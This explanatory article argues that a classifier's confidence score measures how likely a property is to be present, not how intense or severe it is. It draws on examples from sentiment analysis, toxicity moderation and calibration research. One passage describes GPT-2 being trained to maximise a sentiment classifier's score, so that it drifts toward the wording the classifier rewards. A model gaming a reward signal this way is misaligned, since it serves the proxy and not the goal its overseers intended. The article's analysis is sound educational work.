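# Misusing classifier confidence as a measure of how strongly a property is present

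## What a classifier's score is and how it gets misread

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, or safe and unsafe messages. It usually also returns a confidence score for each class, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the text belongs to that class. Many people who build on classifiers misread this score as a measure of how positive the review is or how harmful the message is. Google's *Safety settings*, a page of the documentation for its Gemini language models, compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might find the second more severe. Gemini's adjustable filters block text based only on probability, so a developer who blocks only the highest probability level stops the text most likely to be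 unsafe, which may not be the most severe text.

Intensity is how strongly a property is present in a text. When the property is a harm, its intensity is called severity. A confidence score concerns whether the property is present, not how intense or severe it is.

### From labels to a score

Suppose someone wants a program that recognises positive film reviews. They start with reviews that people have labelled 1 for positive or 0 for negative. A lukewarm recommendation and a rave both get a 1, so the labels don't record the difference between them, though the labellers may well have noticed it.

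Logistic regression is one of the simplest methods that can learn from such labels, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a small example. They describe each review by six numbers, called features: the count of words from a positive list, the count from a negative list, whether the word "no" occurs, the count of first- and second-person pronouns, whether there is an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. Training gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against. Training also sets a constant, the bias b. To score a new review, the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up:

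z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b

The sum z is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Jurafsky and Martin's sample review describes a film as hokey and second-rate but also enjoyable, with a great cast. With the weights they chose for illustration, the review's logit is 0.833 and its score is 0.70. Solving the formula for z gives z = ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0.833 therefore means odds of about 2.3 to 1 that the review is positive.

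Jurafsky and Martin describe z, the logit, as a weighted sum of the evidence for the class. In their example, the exclamation-mark feature has a weight of 2.0, so replacing one full stop in the review with an exclamation mark raises z to 2.833 and the score from 0.70 to 0.94. The score rises because the text now contains one more feature that, under these weights, is evidence of a positive review, though the reviewer may like the film no better than before.

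Modern classifiers use features learned by a neural network instead of a hand-written list, but a yes/no classifier still commonly ends by passing a logit through a sigmoid. With three or more classes, a related function called softmax turns one logit per class into probabilities that add up to 1.

The sigmoid is nearly straight around zero and flattens towards both ends. The effect on a few logits looks like this:

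| Logit | Odds for the class | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.016 |

Each increase of 2 in the logit multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but the score rises less each time. This crowding of scores near 0 and 1 is called saturation. A service that rounds its scores to one decimal place would return 1.0 for both of the last two rows. It can be useful to convert scores back to logits, which spreads them out again, but a logit is still the log-odds of belonging to the class and, like the score, doesn't measure the amount of praise or toxicity.

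To turn a score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold and assigns every text that scores above it to the class. Jurafsky and Martin use 0.5. This is a proper use of the score, and so is reading it as a probability. In Google's beginner lesson *Logistic regression*, a spam model's output of 0.932 means a 93.2% probability that the email is spam.

The threshold can be something other than 0.5. Let p be the probability that a message is unsafe. If letting an unsafe message through is four times as harmful as blocking a safe one, blocking does less expected harm whenever 4p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 0.2. Severity matters a great deal in that calculation, but it enters through the harm assigned to each kind of error, which the operator has to get from somewhere other than p.

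### What calibration guarantees

Calculations like this one need scores that behave as probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, defines this to mean that about 80% of the samples scored near 0.8 belong to the class. To check calibration, one groups texts by score and counts how many in each group belong to the class. Many classifiers fail this check. Naive Bayes, which treats each clue as independent, tends to push its scores to 0 or 1 when the clues overlap. Random forests, which average many decision trees, seldom give scores near 0 or 1. The usual fix is to fit a second function, on fresh data, that maps the raw scores to the observed frequencies.

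Calibration does not correct the misreading either. Suppose that 1,000 comments score 0.8 and 800 of them are toxic. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, whether the 800 are all mild insults or all death threats. Calibration also does not order texts by severity. Of the two standard methods in scikit-learn, one preserves the ranking of the texts and the other can only add ties, so a mild insult that outscored a threat before calibration will still score at least as high as the threat afterwards.

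Calibration also holds only for a particular population of texts. Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, was for years the default tool for research on online abuse. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until December 31, 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study it. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which resembles no real comment section. On such a dataset, a score of 0.8 means the odds that a comment is toxic are 4 to 1. In a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, and where toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise look as they did in the dataset, a comment with the same score has about a 17% chance of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the score does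 not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators.

### "Is it?" and "how much?"

Sentiment is the mildest case. Suppose one reviewer writes "A good film, nicely acted" and another writes "I have seen it eleven times and I still can't talk after the ending". The first review is clearly positive. The second clearly expresses stronger feeling, but readers have to infer that it is positive, because being unable to talk is not obviously a compliment.

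Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave a conversation. A comment can clearly meet that definition and still be fairly mild. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave "Your comment is stupid and wrong" a 93% probability of being toxic. That is a reasonable probability, because the comment is certainly rude, but it would be an absurd measure of severity, because it would leave only seven points for everything from slurs to threats of murder. Google's *commentanalyzer v1alpha1.comments*, the technical reference for Perspective, lists probability as the default score type. When Jigsaw wanted to measure severity, it set up a separate contest. San José State University's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity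 of Toxic Comments* explains that entrants scored about 14,000 comments, and the organisers compared those scores with human judgements of which comment in a pair was worse.

The robot sentences are an example involving harm. Google's cloud platform scores whether a sentence counts as unsafe separately from how bad the injury in it is. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, either score can be high while the other is low.

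### How a probability becomes a magnitude

Trustwise's *Toxicity*, a vendor's documentation page, shifts from one question to the other within two sentences. It first says that the metric is for judging whether a text is toxic, then that a higher score means the text is more toxic. The wording seems natural because "toxicity score" sounds like an amount and the number runs from 0 to 1, like a gauge reading.

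In *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users*, Štajner, Yenikent and Franco-Salvador (2020) also explicitly suggest that the class probability might serve as a measure of emotional intensity, and they offer evidence for it. They acknowledge that emotionality is a matter of degree, but for practical reasons they had three annotators label posts simply as emotional or not, and they trained their classifier on the posts where all three agreed. In an additional test on 1,000 Twitter posts, the annotators also marked each post as easy or difficult to label. Easy non-emotional posts got a probability between 85% and 99% for the "no" class, and difficult posts got one between 40% and 60%. This pattern covered over 94% of the test posts.

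However, the annotators had marked difficulty, so the result is good evidence that the probability tracks how hard a post is to classify. Intensity may well vary with difficulty near the boundary, since many of the disputed posts in the original data mixed emotional and factual statements, and the annotators differed in how much emotion they required before they said yes. But nobody rated how emotional any post was. The figures also don't show whether the probability tracks intensity among clearly emotional posts, where telling mild pleasure from fury would matter most for an application that needs intensity.

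Most systems treat a classifier's score as the amount of a property present, without any justification. They usually do this by sorting by the score, averaging it, subtracting one class's score from another's, or maximising it, all of which only make sense for an amount.

A moderator might work down a queue of comments from the highest toxicity score, believing that the worst come first. That order works well if she wants to see the surest violations first, but if she has only an hour and wants to spend it on threats, some may be too far down the queue for her to reach.

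Averaging scores requires a stronger assumption, that a difference of 0.1 represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. *Financial Context-Rich Strategy for Actor-Critic based Agents* (2026), which describes a stock-trading program, scores each news headline with FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text. It gives each score a plus or minus sign according to the label and uses the day's mean to measure the market's mood. A headline about slightly better earnings that FinBERT labels positive with 95% confidence then raises the mean more than news of a spectacular but contested merger labeled positive with 60% confidence.

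Subtraction is common in the same field. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), also on trading, has a small language model classify each article as positive, negative or neutral, and defines sentiment as P(positive) − P(negative). *From Noisy News Sentiment Scores to Interpretable Temporal Dynamics* (2026) uses the same difference with FinBERT's probabilities. The result runs from −1 to 1, so it is easy to misread as a scale of how strongly positive or negative an article is. An article can score close to zero because the model gives nearly all the probability to neutral, or because it splits the probability evenly between positive and negative, as it could for a passionate piece with a mixed verdict. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* describes the neutral probability as an automatic "confidence weight" that pulls the score towards zero. This description is accurate, and it is a reason not to read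 the score as strength of feeling.

A classifier's score becomes a target when a model is trained to maximise it. *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, an early Hugging Face tutorial, trains the small language model GPT-2 to continue film reviews and uses a sentiment classifier's output as the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. The difference between the classifier's confidence and the strength of the sentiment matters in a new way here, because the model is writing the texts instead of people who have a film to review. Training shifts the model towards wording that the classifier labels positive with the most confidence, and a plain "great film, I loved it" may be rewarded as highly as more enthusiastic praise.

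## Why a correct probability can put intensities in the wrong order

Sorting and averaging scores does much of its harm because a more intense text doesn't always get a higher score. Classifier mistakes are only part of the reason. Under a simple model of how people label texts, a classifier can return exactly the right probability for each of two comments and still rank the milder one higher.

### The threshold model

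Suppose that raters have to decide whether a comment is toxic. The comment has some intensity, θ, but no rater perceives it exactly. People bring different experiences to a text, guess differently at its tone, and may change their minds on another day. Each rater therefore perceives θ plus some noise, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. The value of σ represents the comment's ambiguity: it is small when everyone reads the comment in the same way and large when readings vary. A rater answers yes if the perceived intensity is above a cut-off, τ. The probability of a yes for a text x is then

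P(yes | x) = Φ((θ(x) − τ) / σ(x))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that looks much like the sigmoid. The fraction inside it is the text's distance from the cut-off divided by the text's ambiguity.

Econometricians use this equation for many kinds of yes/no outcomes. Sarrias (2023), in *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R*, calls it the location-scale binary model. An early application was a 1995 analysis of opinions on abortion policy, in which the amount of noise varied from person to person.

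Suppose τ is 1 and there are two comments. One is a plain insult with an intensity of 2. Almost everyone reads it the same way, so its σ is 0.4. The other is a politely worded call to strip a group of its rights. Its intensity is 4, but its σ is 3 because some readers see a monstrous proposal and others see an opinion about policy.

| Comment | θ | σ | (θ − τ)/σ | Probability of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
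| Plain insult | 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.994 |
| Polite call to remove rights | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.84 |

The call is three times as far above the cut-off as the insult, but it is 7.5 times as ambiguous, so it gets the lower score. Both scores are correct. For example, 84% of raters would say yes to the call. The call would score higher than the insult only if its σ fell below 1.2.

The numbers are illustrative, but such texts exist. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for moderation by language models, includes a sentence saying that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It contains no slur, and human raters placed it in the top two of five toxicity levels. Of the three language models whose verdicts Hu shows, two flagged it and one let it through. Letting it through was an error, but in the threshold model the call to remove rights ranks too low without anyone making an error.

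Below the cut-off, ambiguity raises scores instead of lowering them. A harmless joke with an intensity of 0 and a σ of 3 scores 0.37, because many readers take it badly. A clear remark that falls just short of toxic, with an intensity of 0.8 and a σ of 0.4, scores only 0.31. On both sides of the cut-off, ambiguity pulls scores towards 0.5.

### When the score does order texts by intensity

If every text has the same σ, the scores rank the texts correctly by intensity. With σ at 0.4 and τ still at 1, texts with intensities of 1, 2 and 3 score 0.50, 0.994 and almost exactly 1. But the spacing is badly wrong, since the first step in intensity adds 0.494 to the score and the second adds about 0.006. A moderator could use these scores to sort a queue, but a researcher who averaged them would treat the second step as almost no increase.

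Equal ambiguity guarantees the right order only if the texts also differ along a single dimension and share the same cut-off. That is doubtful for toxicity, because threats, obscenity and insults are different things, and a rater may call a swear word toxic more readily than a veiled threat. The conditions are more likely to hold for a narrow set of texts, such as short reviews of one kind of product, than for everything people post in a forum.

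Standard classifiers assume that every input is equally noisy, even though labellers disagree more about some inputs than others. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) explains this by giving each class a hidden utility, made up of a fixed part that depends on the input and a random part. The label is the class with the highest utility. If the random parts all come independently from one particular distribution, the Gumbel, the probabilities are exactly those of the softmax function, so ordinary training implicitly assumes the same noise for every input.

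A flexible neural network can still learn the right probabilities when that assumption is false, but its logit then reflects both intensity and ambiguity. The insult gets a high logit partly because it is clear. Collier and colleagues instead had the network estimate the noise separately for each input, which improved accuracy and calibration on several image-classification tasks. One could try the same for comments, discarding the estimated σ and using θ to measure intensity.

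Yes/no labels don't contain enough information to separate intensity from noise. A probability of 0.994 fits a comment with an intensity of 2 and a σ of 0.4 as well as one with an intensity of 8.5 and a σ of 3. The probability depends only on how far the intensity is above the threshold, divided by σ, so collecting more yes/no answers about the same comment would never distinguish the two cases. A model that returns both numbers has to rely on assumptions about how intensity and noise depend on the text.

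The same problem arises in research on academic careers. Sarrias fits separate logistic regressions to the promotions of male and female assistant professors. Each published article raises the logit of promotion by 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women. This gap could mean that women get less than half the credit for their work, but the sociologist Paul Allison pointed out that it could also arise if both got equal credit and unobserved factors made women's careers more variable. More noise shrinks every coefficient, just as it shrinks the score of the polite call.

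### Why recalibration cannot repair the order

The two common ways to recalibrate scores are Platt scaling, which passes the score through a fitted sigmoid, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. As the previous section noted, neither reverses the order of two scores. (A Platt curve could slope downwards in principle, but only if the classifier were worse than guessing.) Recalibration could therefore bring the insult's 0.994 level with the call's 0.84, but not below it. In this example a good method would leave both numbers unchanged, because they already match the frequencies.

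Calibration can improve a lot while the order stays fixed, as Hu's results show. Six general-purpose language models decided whether to flag about 1,400 texts from seven safety datasets, and all six were overconfident. Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number. That number ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across the models, and the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With a temperature of 9, logits of 9 and 4.5 become 1 and 0.5, so scores of 0.9999 and 0.989 drop to 0.73 and 0.62. The new scores could lead to different decisions, but the same text still ranks higher.

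A correction that used more than the score, such as a separate curve for polite comments, could change the order. But as long as the targets are yes/no labels, the best it can do is return 0.994 for the insult and 0.84 for the call. If an earlier error had put the call first, a successful correction would move it to second place.

### Perfect classifiers and changing base rates

Two other arguments lead to the same conclusion without relying on the threshold model. If every comment had an undisputed label and a classifier learned to assign all of them with complete certainty, it would return 1 for each toxic comment and 0 for each of the others. A mild insult and a death threat would both get 1, so the scores would contain no information about which is worse.

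Real classifiers give toxic comments different scores only because some uncertainty remains in the labels or the classifier. If those differences happen to follow severity, the relationship depends on that uncertainty. A better classifier may therefore weaken the relationship, whereas improving an instrument that measured severity should not.

The other argument is about the base rate, the share of texts in a population that belong to the class. As the forum example in the previous section showed, a calibrated score doesn't carry over to a population with a different share of toxic comments. Suppose a comment scores 0.90 in a forum where 10% of comments are toxic. The starting odds of toxicity are 1 to 9, and a score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the comment's features must be 81 times as common among toxic comments as among the rest. In a forum where 1% of comments are toxic,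 the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 81 gives the same comment odds of 81 to 99, or a probability of 0.45.

The correct score has halved, although the comment's wording and severity are unchanged. The ranking within each forum stays the same, because the change divides every comment's odds by 11. But the order can change when the two forums are ranked together. A comment with much weaker evidence against it, whose features are only 20 times as common among toxic comments as among other comments, would score 0.69 in the first forum and outrank the original comment posted in the second.

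The threshold model is compatible with this argument even though it has no base rate, because it describes how different raters respond to a single text. A classifier has limited evidence about each text, so it has to treat texts with the same features alike, and the share of those texts that are toxic depends on where they come from. A score can be well below 1 because people would disagree about the text, because the classifier can't distinguish it from harmless ones, or both.

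### Certainty, rater share and intensity

Intensity is different from both the model's certainty, which is how sure the model is about the label, and the rater share, which is the fraction of human raters who put the text in the class. People use the word "confidence" for certainty, often hope that it reflects the rater share, and then treat it as intensity.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidence can differ from the share of raters who see a property, because many datasets reduce several raters' answers to one label by majority vote. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic. A panel of five raters would return a toxic majority about 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 would do so about 98% of the time. A classifier that predicted the large panel's verdicts with perfect calibration would give this comment 0.98, even though 40% of people would not call it toxic.

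Machine-learning researchers make a related distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Collier and colleagues explain that aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, including disagreement among labellers, and that more data can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and more data reduces it. A single class probability doesn't show how much each source contributed to it.

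Some newer products return different numbers for different types of question. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two of them, Jev and Laya, which take ordinary text but return typed answers instead of prose. One type of question returns the probability that a yes/no proposition is true. Another returns a choice, the probabilities of all the options and a separate confidence value. A third places the text on an ordered scale of two to ten levels, which the user describes in words.

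That last output at least comes from a question about degree, but only a comparison with severity can show whether it measures severity. Mazzoni and Failla did an exploratory comparison of it with the category scores of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Close agreement would not show that the output measures severity, because Detoxify's scores are themselves class probabilities.

### An audit of confidence against human disagreement

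Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether a model's certainty follows the share of raters who call a comment toxic. The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million online comments that records this share for each one. Most came from a sample that overrepresented disputed comments, which between 20% and 80% of raters had called toxic, and about 25,000 came from a random sample that reflected ordinary traffic.

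An anonymised commercial model of the same general type as Jev and Laya then gave a probability that each comment was toxic. The wording of the question followed the definition the raters had used. Yadav treated the model as uncertain when its probability was near 0.5, and the raters as divided when the share who called the comment toxic was near 0.5.

The two were almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, of −0.04. Yadav also checked whether the model's uncertainty could identify the quarter of comments that divided raters most. A comment from that quarter ranked above a less disputed one 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The model gave 0.96 to a sarcastic comment thanking somebody for demonstrating their "lack of a functioning brain", while 59% of raters called it toxic.

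In ordinary traffic, comments that the model scored at about 0.97 had an average rater share of only 0.49, so it would have been badly misleading to read 0.97 as near-unanimous condemnation. Isotonic regression reduced the average gap between the model's probabilities and the rater shares from 0.33 to 0.13. The remaining gap suggests that the model was also putting comments in the wrong order relative to their rater shares.

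The result does not hold for every classifier. Yadav compared several systems on 435 comments scored by all of them, again checking how often a disputed comment received a higher uncertainty than a less disputed one. This happened 75% of the time for Perspective and 77% for the version of Detoxify trained on Civil Comments, but 56% for the commercial model. Perspective had also trained on Civil Comments, possibly on the same comments used in the test, so both specialist classifiers had an advantage. But an older version of Detoxify, trained on a different collection, still reached 65%. Training on labels from many raters may teach a classifier where people disagree, whereas a general-purpose model applying a written definition has less information about this.

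Yadav also reports evidence for reading the toxicity probability as a degree of toxicity. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, the commercial model's probability had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with a continuous severity score. The severity score comes from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that infer a position on a scale from many raters' answers.

A correlation of 0.79 may be weaker support than it seems, because it covers harmless and hateful comments together and much of it could come from telling the two groups apart. If half the comments were hateful, and these were also the more severe half, a perfect classifier that returned only 0s and 1s would reach 0.87 without ordering the comments within either group. The commercial model was far from perfect on this dataset, so some of its correlation probably comes from ordering comments within the groups. A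 moderator who wants to find the worst hateful comments still needs a correlation calculated on hateful comments alone.

### Why rater share is not intensity either

Ranking comments by the share of raters who apply the label has the same fault as ranking them by a perfectly calibrated score, because the threshold model describes exactly that share. A comment that everybody finds slightly rude has a rater share of 1. With enough raters, 99.4% would label the insult toxic and 84% would label the call to remove rights toxic, so the insult would still rank higher.

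Yadav adds that we can't tell from the data whether raters disagreed because a comment is subtle or because some of them made a mistake. The share also depends on who the raters are, and raters from another community might disagree about different comments.

Asking raters a second question helps a good deal. Civil Comments also records how many raters called a comment severely toxic, which amounts to a higher cut-off. If this cut-off is 3 in the worked example, less than 1% of raters would call the insult severely toxic, compared with 63% for the call, so the more severe comment now ranks first. The two shares are also enough to solve for θ and σ if the noise is normal and the distance between the cut-offs is known. Ordinal models, which predict ordered levels such as mild and severe, extend the same equation to several cut-offs.

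Even ordered answers may not show which of two groups has the higher average. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) examines survey questions that people answer with levels such as "very happy" or "not too happy". With the standard models, researchers can't establish which group is happier on average unless both groups have exactly the same variance in happiness. Otherwise, stretching one part of the hidden happiness scale can reverse the result without changing anyone's answer.

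For example, suppose we replace each perceived intensity u of the two comments with −e^(−u), which compresses the top of the scale and stretches the bottom. Every rater still gives the same answers, because the cut-offs move with the scale. But the call's average is now −1.65, below the insult's average of about −0.15, because the minority who saw nothing wrong with the call now lie very far down the scale.

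Comparing medians is safer because, however the scale is stretched, more than half of the raters place the call above the higher cut-off and more than half place the insult below it. It therefore makes sense to define a text's intensity by its median reading, and to be wary of claims about how many times more severe one text is than another.

### Probability and degree of membership

The distinction between the probability of belonging to a class and the degree of belonging to it is much older than toxicity classifiers. *Fuzzy sets* (Zadeh, 1965) introduced sets to which things can belong partly. Zadeh's example was the set of numbers much greater than 1, in which 5 has a grade of membership of 0.01, 10 has a grade of 0.2 and 100 has a grade of 0.95. The grades run from 0 to 1 like probabilities, but Zadeh described the idea as "completely nonstatistical in nature". The grade of 0.2 reflects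 the vagueness of the words "much greater", not uncertainty about the number 10.

The computer scientist James Bezdek later gave the best-known illustration. A very thirsty traveller finds two bottles. The liquid in the first has a membership of 0.91 in the set of drinkable liquids, and the liquid in the second has a 0.91 probability of being drinkable. The first might be something like swamp water, which is unpleasant but fairly close to drinkable. The second is probably fine, but there is a 9% chance that it is something like hydrochloric acid. The traveller should choose the first bottle. If a chemist then tests both liquids, the probability becomes 1 or 0, while the membership remains 0.91. Similarly, reading a review usually settles whether it is positive, but positive reviews still differ in how positive they are.

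Some probabilists replied that this second kind of number was unnecessary. Zadeh recalls in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory* that Loginov proposed in 1966 that a grade of membership is a conditional probability. On this view, a man of 1.85 metres is tall to degree 0.8 if the probability that someone of his height would be called tall is 0.8. Cattaneo (2017) considers this likelihood reading probably the oldest interpretation of fuzzy sets.

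In *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, Gaines (1978) interpreted both probabilities and fuzzy degrees using yes/no answers from a population. When the population consists of people, each number is essentially the share of raters who answer yes. Gaines also showed that the rules for calculating with the two kinds of number are closer than they seem. Suppose a comment scores 0.7 for "insulting" and 0.4 for "threatening". The usual fuzzy rule gives "insulting and threatening" the smaller value, 0.4. Probability theory allows any value from 0.1 to 0.4, and the value is 0.4 when everyone who finds the comment threatening also finds it insulting.

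But the two systems still differ. In probability theory, "toxic or not toxic" always has a value of 1. The fuzzy rule for "or" takes the larger value, so the same statement has a value of only 0.6 for a comment that is toxic to degree 0.6. Gaines therefore denied that either logic reduces to the other.

Other disagreements were about what probability is. *The efficacy of fuzzy representations of uncertainty* (Laviolette and Seaman, 1994) lists five arguments that advocates of fuzzy sets relied on. One was that probability measures only objective uncertainty. Bayesian statisticians would reject that, because they use probabilities for degrees of belief.

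The probabilists' reply works well for height because the probability that people call a man tall rises steadily with his height, which anyone can measure separately with a tape measure. For texts, the threshold model also links intensity to the share of people who say yes, but that share depends on ambiguity too, and there is no separate way to measure θ. To use the share as a measure of intensity, one needs separate evidence that ambiguity doesn't vary much among the texts in question.

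## Why short, obvious text tends to score highest

Short, blunt texts tend to be the least ambiguous. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of messages from the social network Parler, gives three examples of scores from Detoxify. A message calling a named person "a lyin POS" scored 0.84, "Catch them and throw them all in prison" scored 0.51, and "Time to boycott Amazon" scored 0.10. Almost anyone would call the insult toxic, but the demand for imprisonment might be about convicted burglars, so a classifier that estimates the probability of toxicity should give the demand a lower score. The researchers instead treated the score as a scale from no toxicity to extreme toxicity, which would make the insult much worse than a demand for mass imprisonment.

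The labels, the training objective and the classifier's reliance on a few telling words all favour short, obvious text. The way a classifier combines the parts of a long text often does too, but it can also favour long or repetitive text.

### Raters agree about blatant wording

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 crude insults and 1,000 sarcastic remarks. Raters agree about the insults, and 990 of them have the label "toxic". Raters disagree about the sarcastic remarks, and only 600 have that label. If the classifier can tell insults from sarcasm, but can't tell which sarcastic remarks got which label, its best scores are 0.99 for every insult and 0.60 for every sarcastic remark, including any sarcastic remarks that may be crueller than all of the insults.

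Missing context also makes labels less consistent. The raters for Civil Comments saw each comment without the one it replied to. Researchers later showed some of the same comments to new raters, along with the comments they replied to. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compares the two sets of labels for 9,903 replies. The original raters called 7.2% of them toxic, and the raters with context called 1.2% toxic. Different people did the rating, so context may not explain the whole gap. But a crude insult probably looks toxic whatever came before it, while the meaning of many other remarks depends on the comment they answer.

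Some evidence suggests that classifiers pick up this difference from the labels. Yadav trained a logistic regression on the words in Civil Comments, using each comment's majority label but not the share of raters behind it. The model was still less certain about a disputed comment than about a less disputed one 70% of the time. But irony doesn't always lower a score. The commercial model in Yadav's audit gave 0.96 to a sarcastic comment about 49 dead victims, while 30% of raters called the comment toxic.

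### The training objective rewards certainty and ignores degree

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that depends on the score p and the label. If the label is 1, the penalty is −ln p, and if the label is 0, it is −ln(1 − p). In terms of the logit z, the penalty for a text labelled 1 is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−z))

The cross-entropy loss on a positive example is 0.127 at a logit of 2, 0.018 at a logit of 4 and 0.0025 at a logit of 6. It never reaches zero, so raising the logit always lowers the loss a little further. If the labels for some kind of text never conflict, its logit can keep growing until training ends, unless the developer adds a penalty for large weights.

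Conflicting labels stop this growth. The slope of the penalty with respect to the logit is p − 1 for a text labelled 1 and p for a text labelled 0. For the sarcastic remarks, the 600 toxic labels push the logit up with a total force of 600(1 − p), and the 400 others push it down with 400p. The forces balance at p = 0.6, a logit of 0.4. For the insults, they balance at p = 0.99, a logit of 4.6.

Cross-entropy also doesn't depend on how strongly a positive example shows the property. Suppose a classifier gives a mild insult a logit of 6 and a death threat a logit of 2, and both texts have the label 1. The total penalty is about 0.129, and swapping the logits doesn't change it, so the loss doesn't favor the order that matches severity.

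When texts are ranked by classifier confidence, their order depends on how much evidence the classifier has learned to find in each, which gives common insults an advantage. A stock insult may occur thousands of times in the training data, and each occurrence can add a little to the weights of its words. An unusually phrased threat gets far fewer such adjustments.

### A few words can be enough

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* how little text a neural network may need to stay confident. In a procedure called input reduction, they estimated how much the model's confidence would fall without each word of an input, then removed the word that mattered least. They repeated this for as long as the model gave the same answer, and searched through several orders of removal to find the shortest input that still produced that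 answer.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" describes an experiment in which words were removed from a model's input one at a time, as long as its answer stayed the same. The models answered questions about a paragraph, answered questions about an image, or decided whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On average, the questions shrank to 2.3 words and the sentences to 1.5, while confidence stayed about the same. When asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on, one model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" remained of the question. People scored 81 out of 100 on the full paragraph questions but only 32 on the reduced versions.

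Feng and colleagues attribute the result largely to overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about fragments that have no right answer. Models saved at earlier stages of training behaved similarly, so training for too long can't be the whole explanation. Additional training that rewarded uncertainty on reduced inputs did help, increasing the length of the shortest paragraph questions from 2.3 to 5.0 words without reducing accuracy on full questions.

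This is good evidence that a classifier can stay confident after a text loses most of its content. It is weaker evidence about ordinary short texts, because the procedure searches for the rare fragments that preserve the classifier's answer. Those fragments also looked almost random to people, whereas a short insult is obvious. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis but give no figures.

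Later work has found more recognisable cues, such as the word "you". Yue had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Among the comments that most raters did not call toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Longer comments contain more pronouns, but the pattern also held among comments of similar length.

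To test whether the pronoun itself was responsible, Yue replaced "you" with "they" in clearly non-toxic replies. Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. For example, Haiku flagged "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy." but not the version with "they". The same change lowered the flag rate for toxic comments from 74.0% to 65.1%, even though insults aimed at a third person are still insulting.

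Direct address is a sensible clue to whether a comment is a personal attack, but not to how bad the attack is. Its effect also varies a lot between systems. When Yue added "you" to comments that lacked it, Haiku's flag rate rose by 4.8 percentage points, while the flag rates of seven dedicated classifiers, each tested at two thresholds, changed by −0.6 to +2.7 points.

### Implicit hostility is harder to detect

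If obvious words raise scores, hostile texts without them should score lower. Researchers often test this with implicit hate, which expresses contempt through stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs. One common source is the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of tweets from the 2021 paper *Latent Hatred*. Another is *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a set of machine-written statements, almost all of them implicit. One ToxiGen statement is that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and doesn't name any group.

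Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, used both collections to audit AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch. They sent the messages to private streams. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages from four datasets, but only 6.8% of those from the two implicit ones. Part of ToxiGen was designed to fool a classifier, so 6.8% may understate how much ordinary implicit hate AutoMod catches.

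In another test, Shukla and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the wording of the same messages. When they added slurs to hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, AutoMod removed every message. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. Both results suggest that AutoMod relied heavily on particular words.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. All five missed too much implicit hate and often relied on group names, such as "black".

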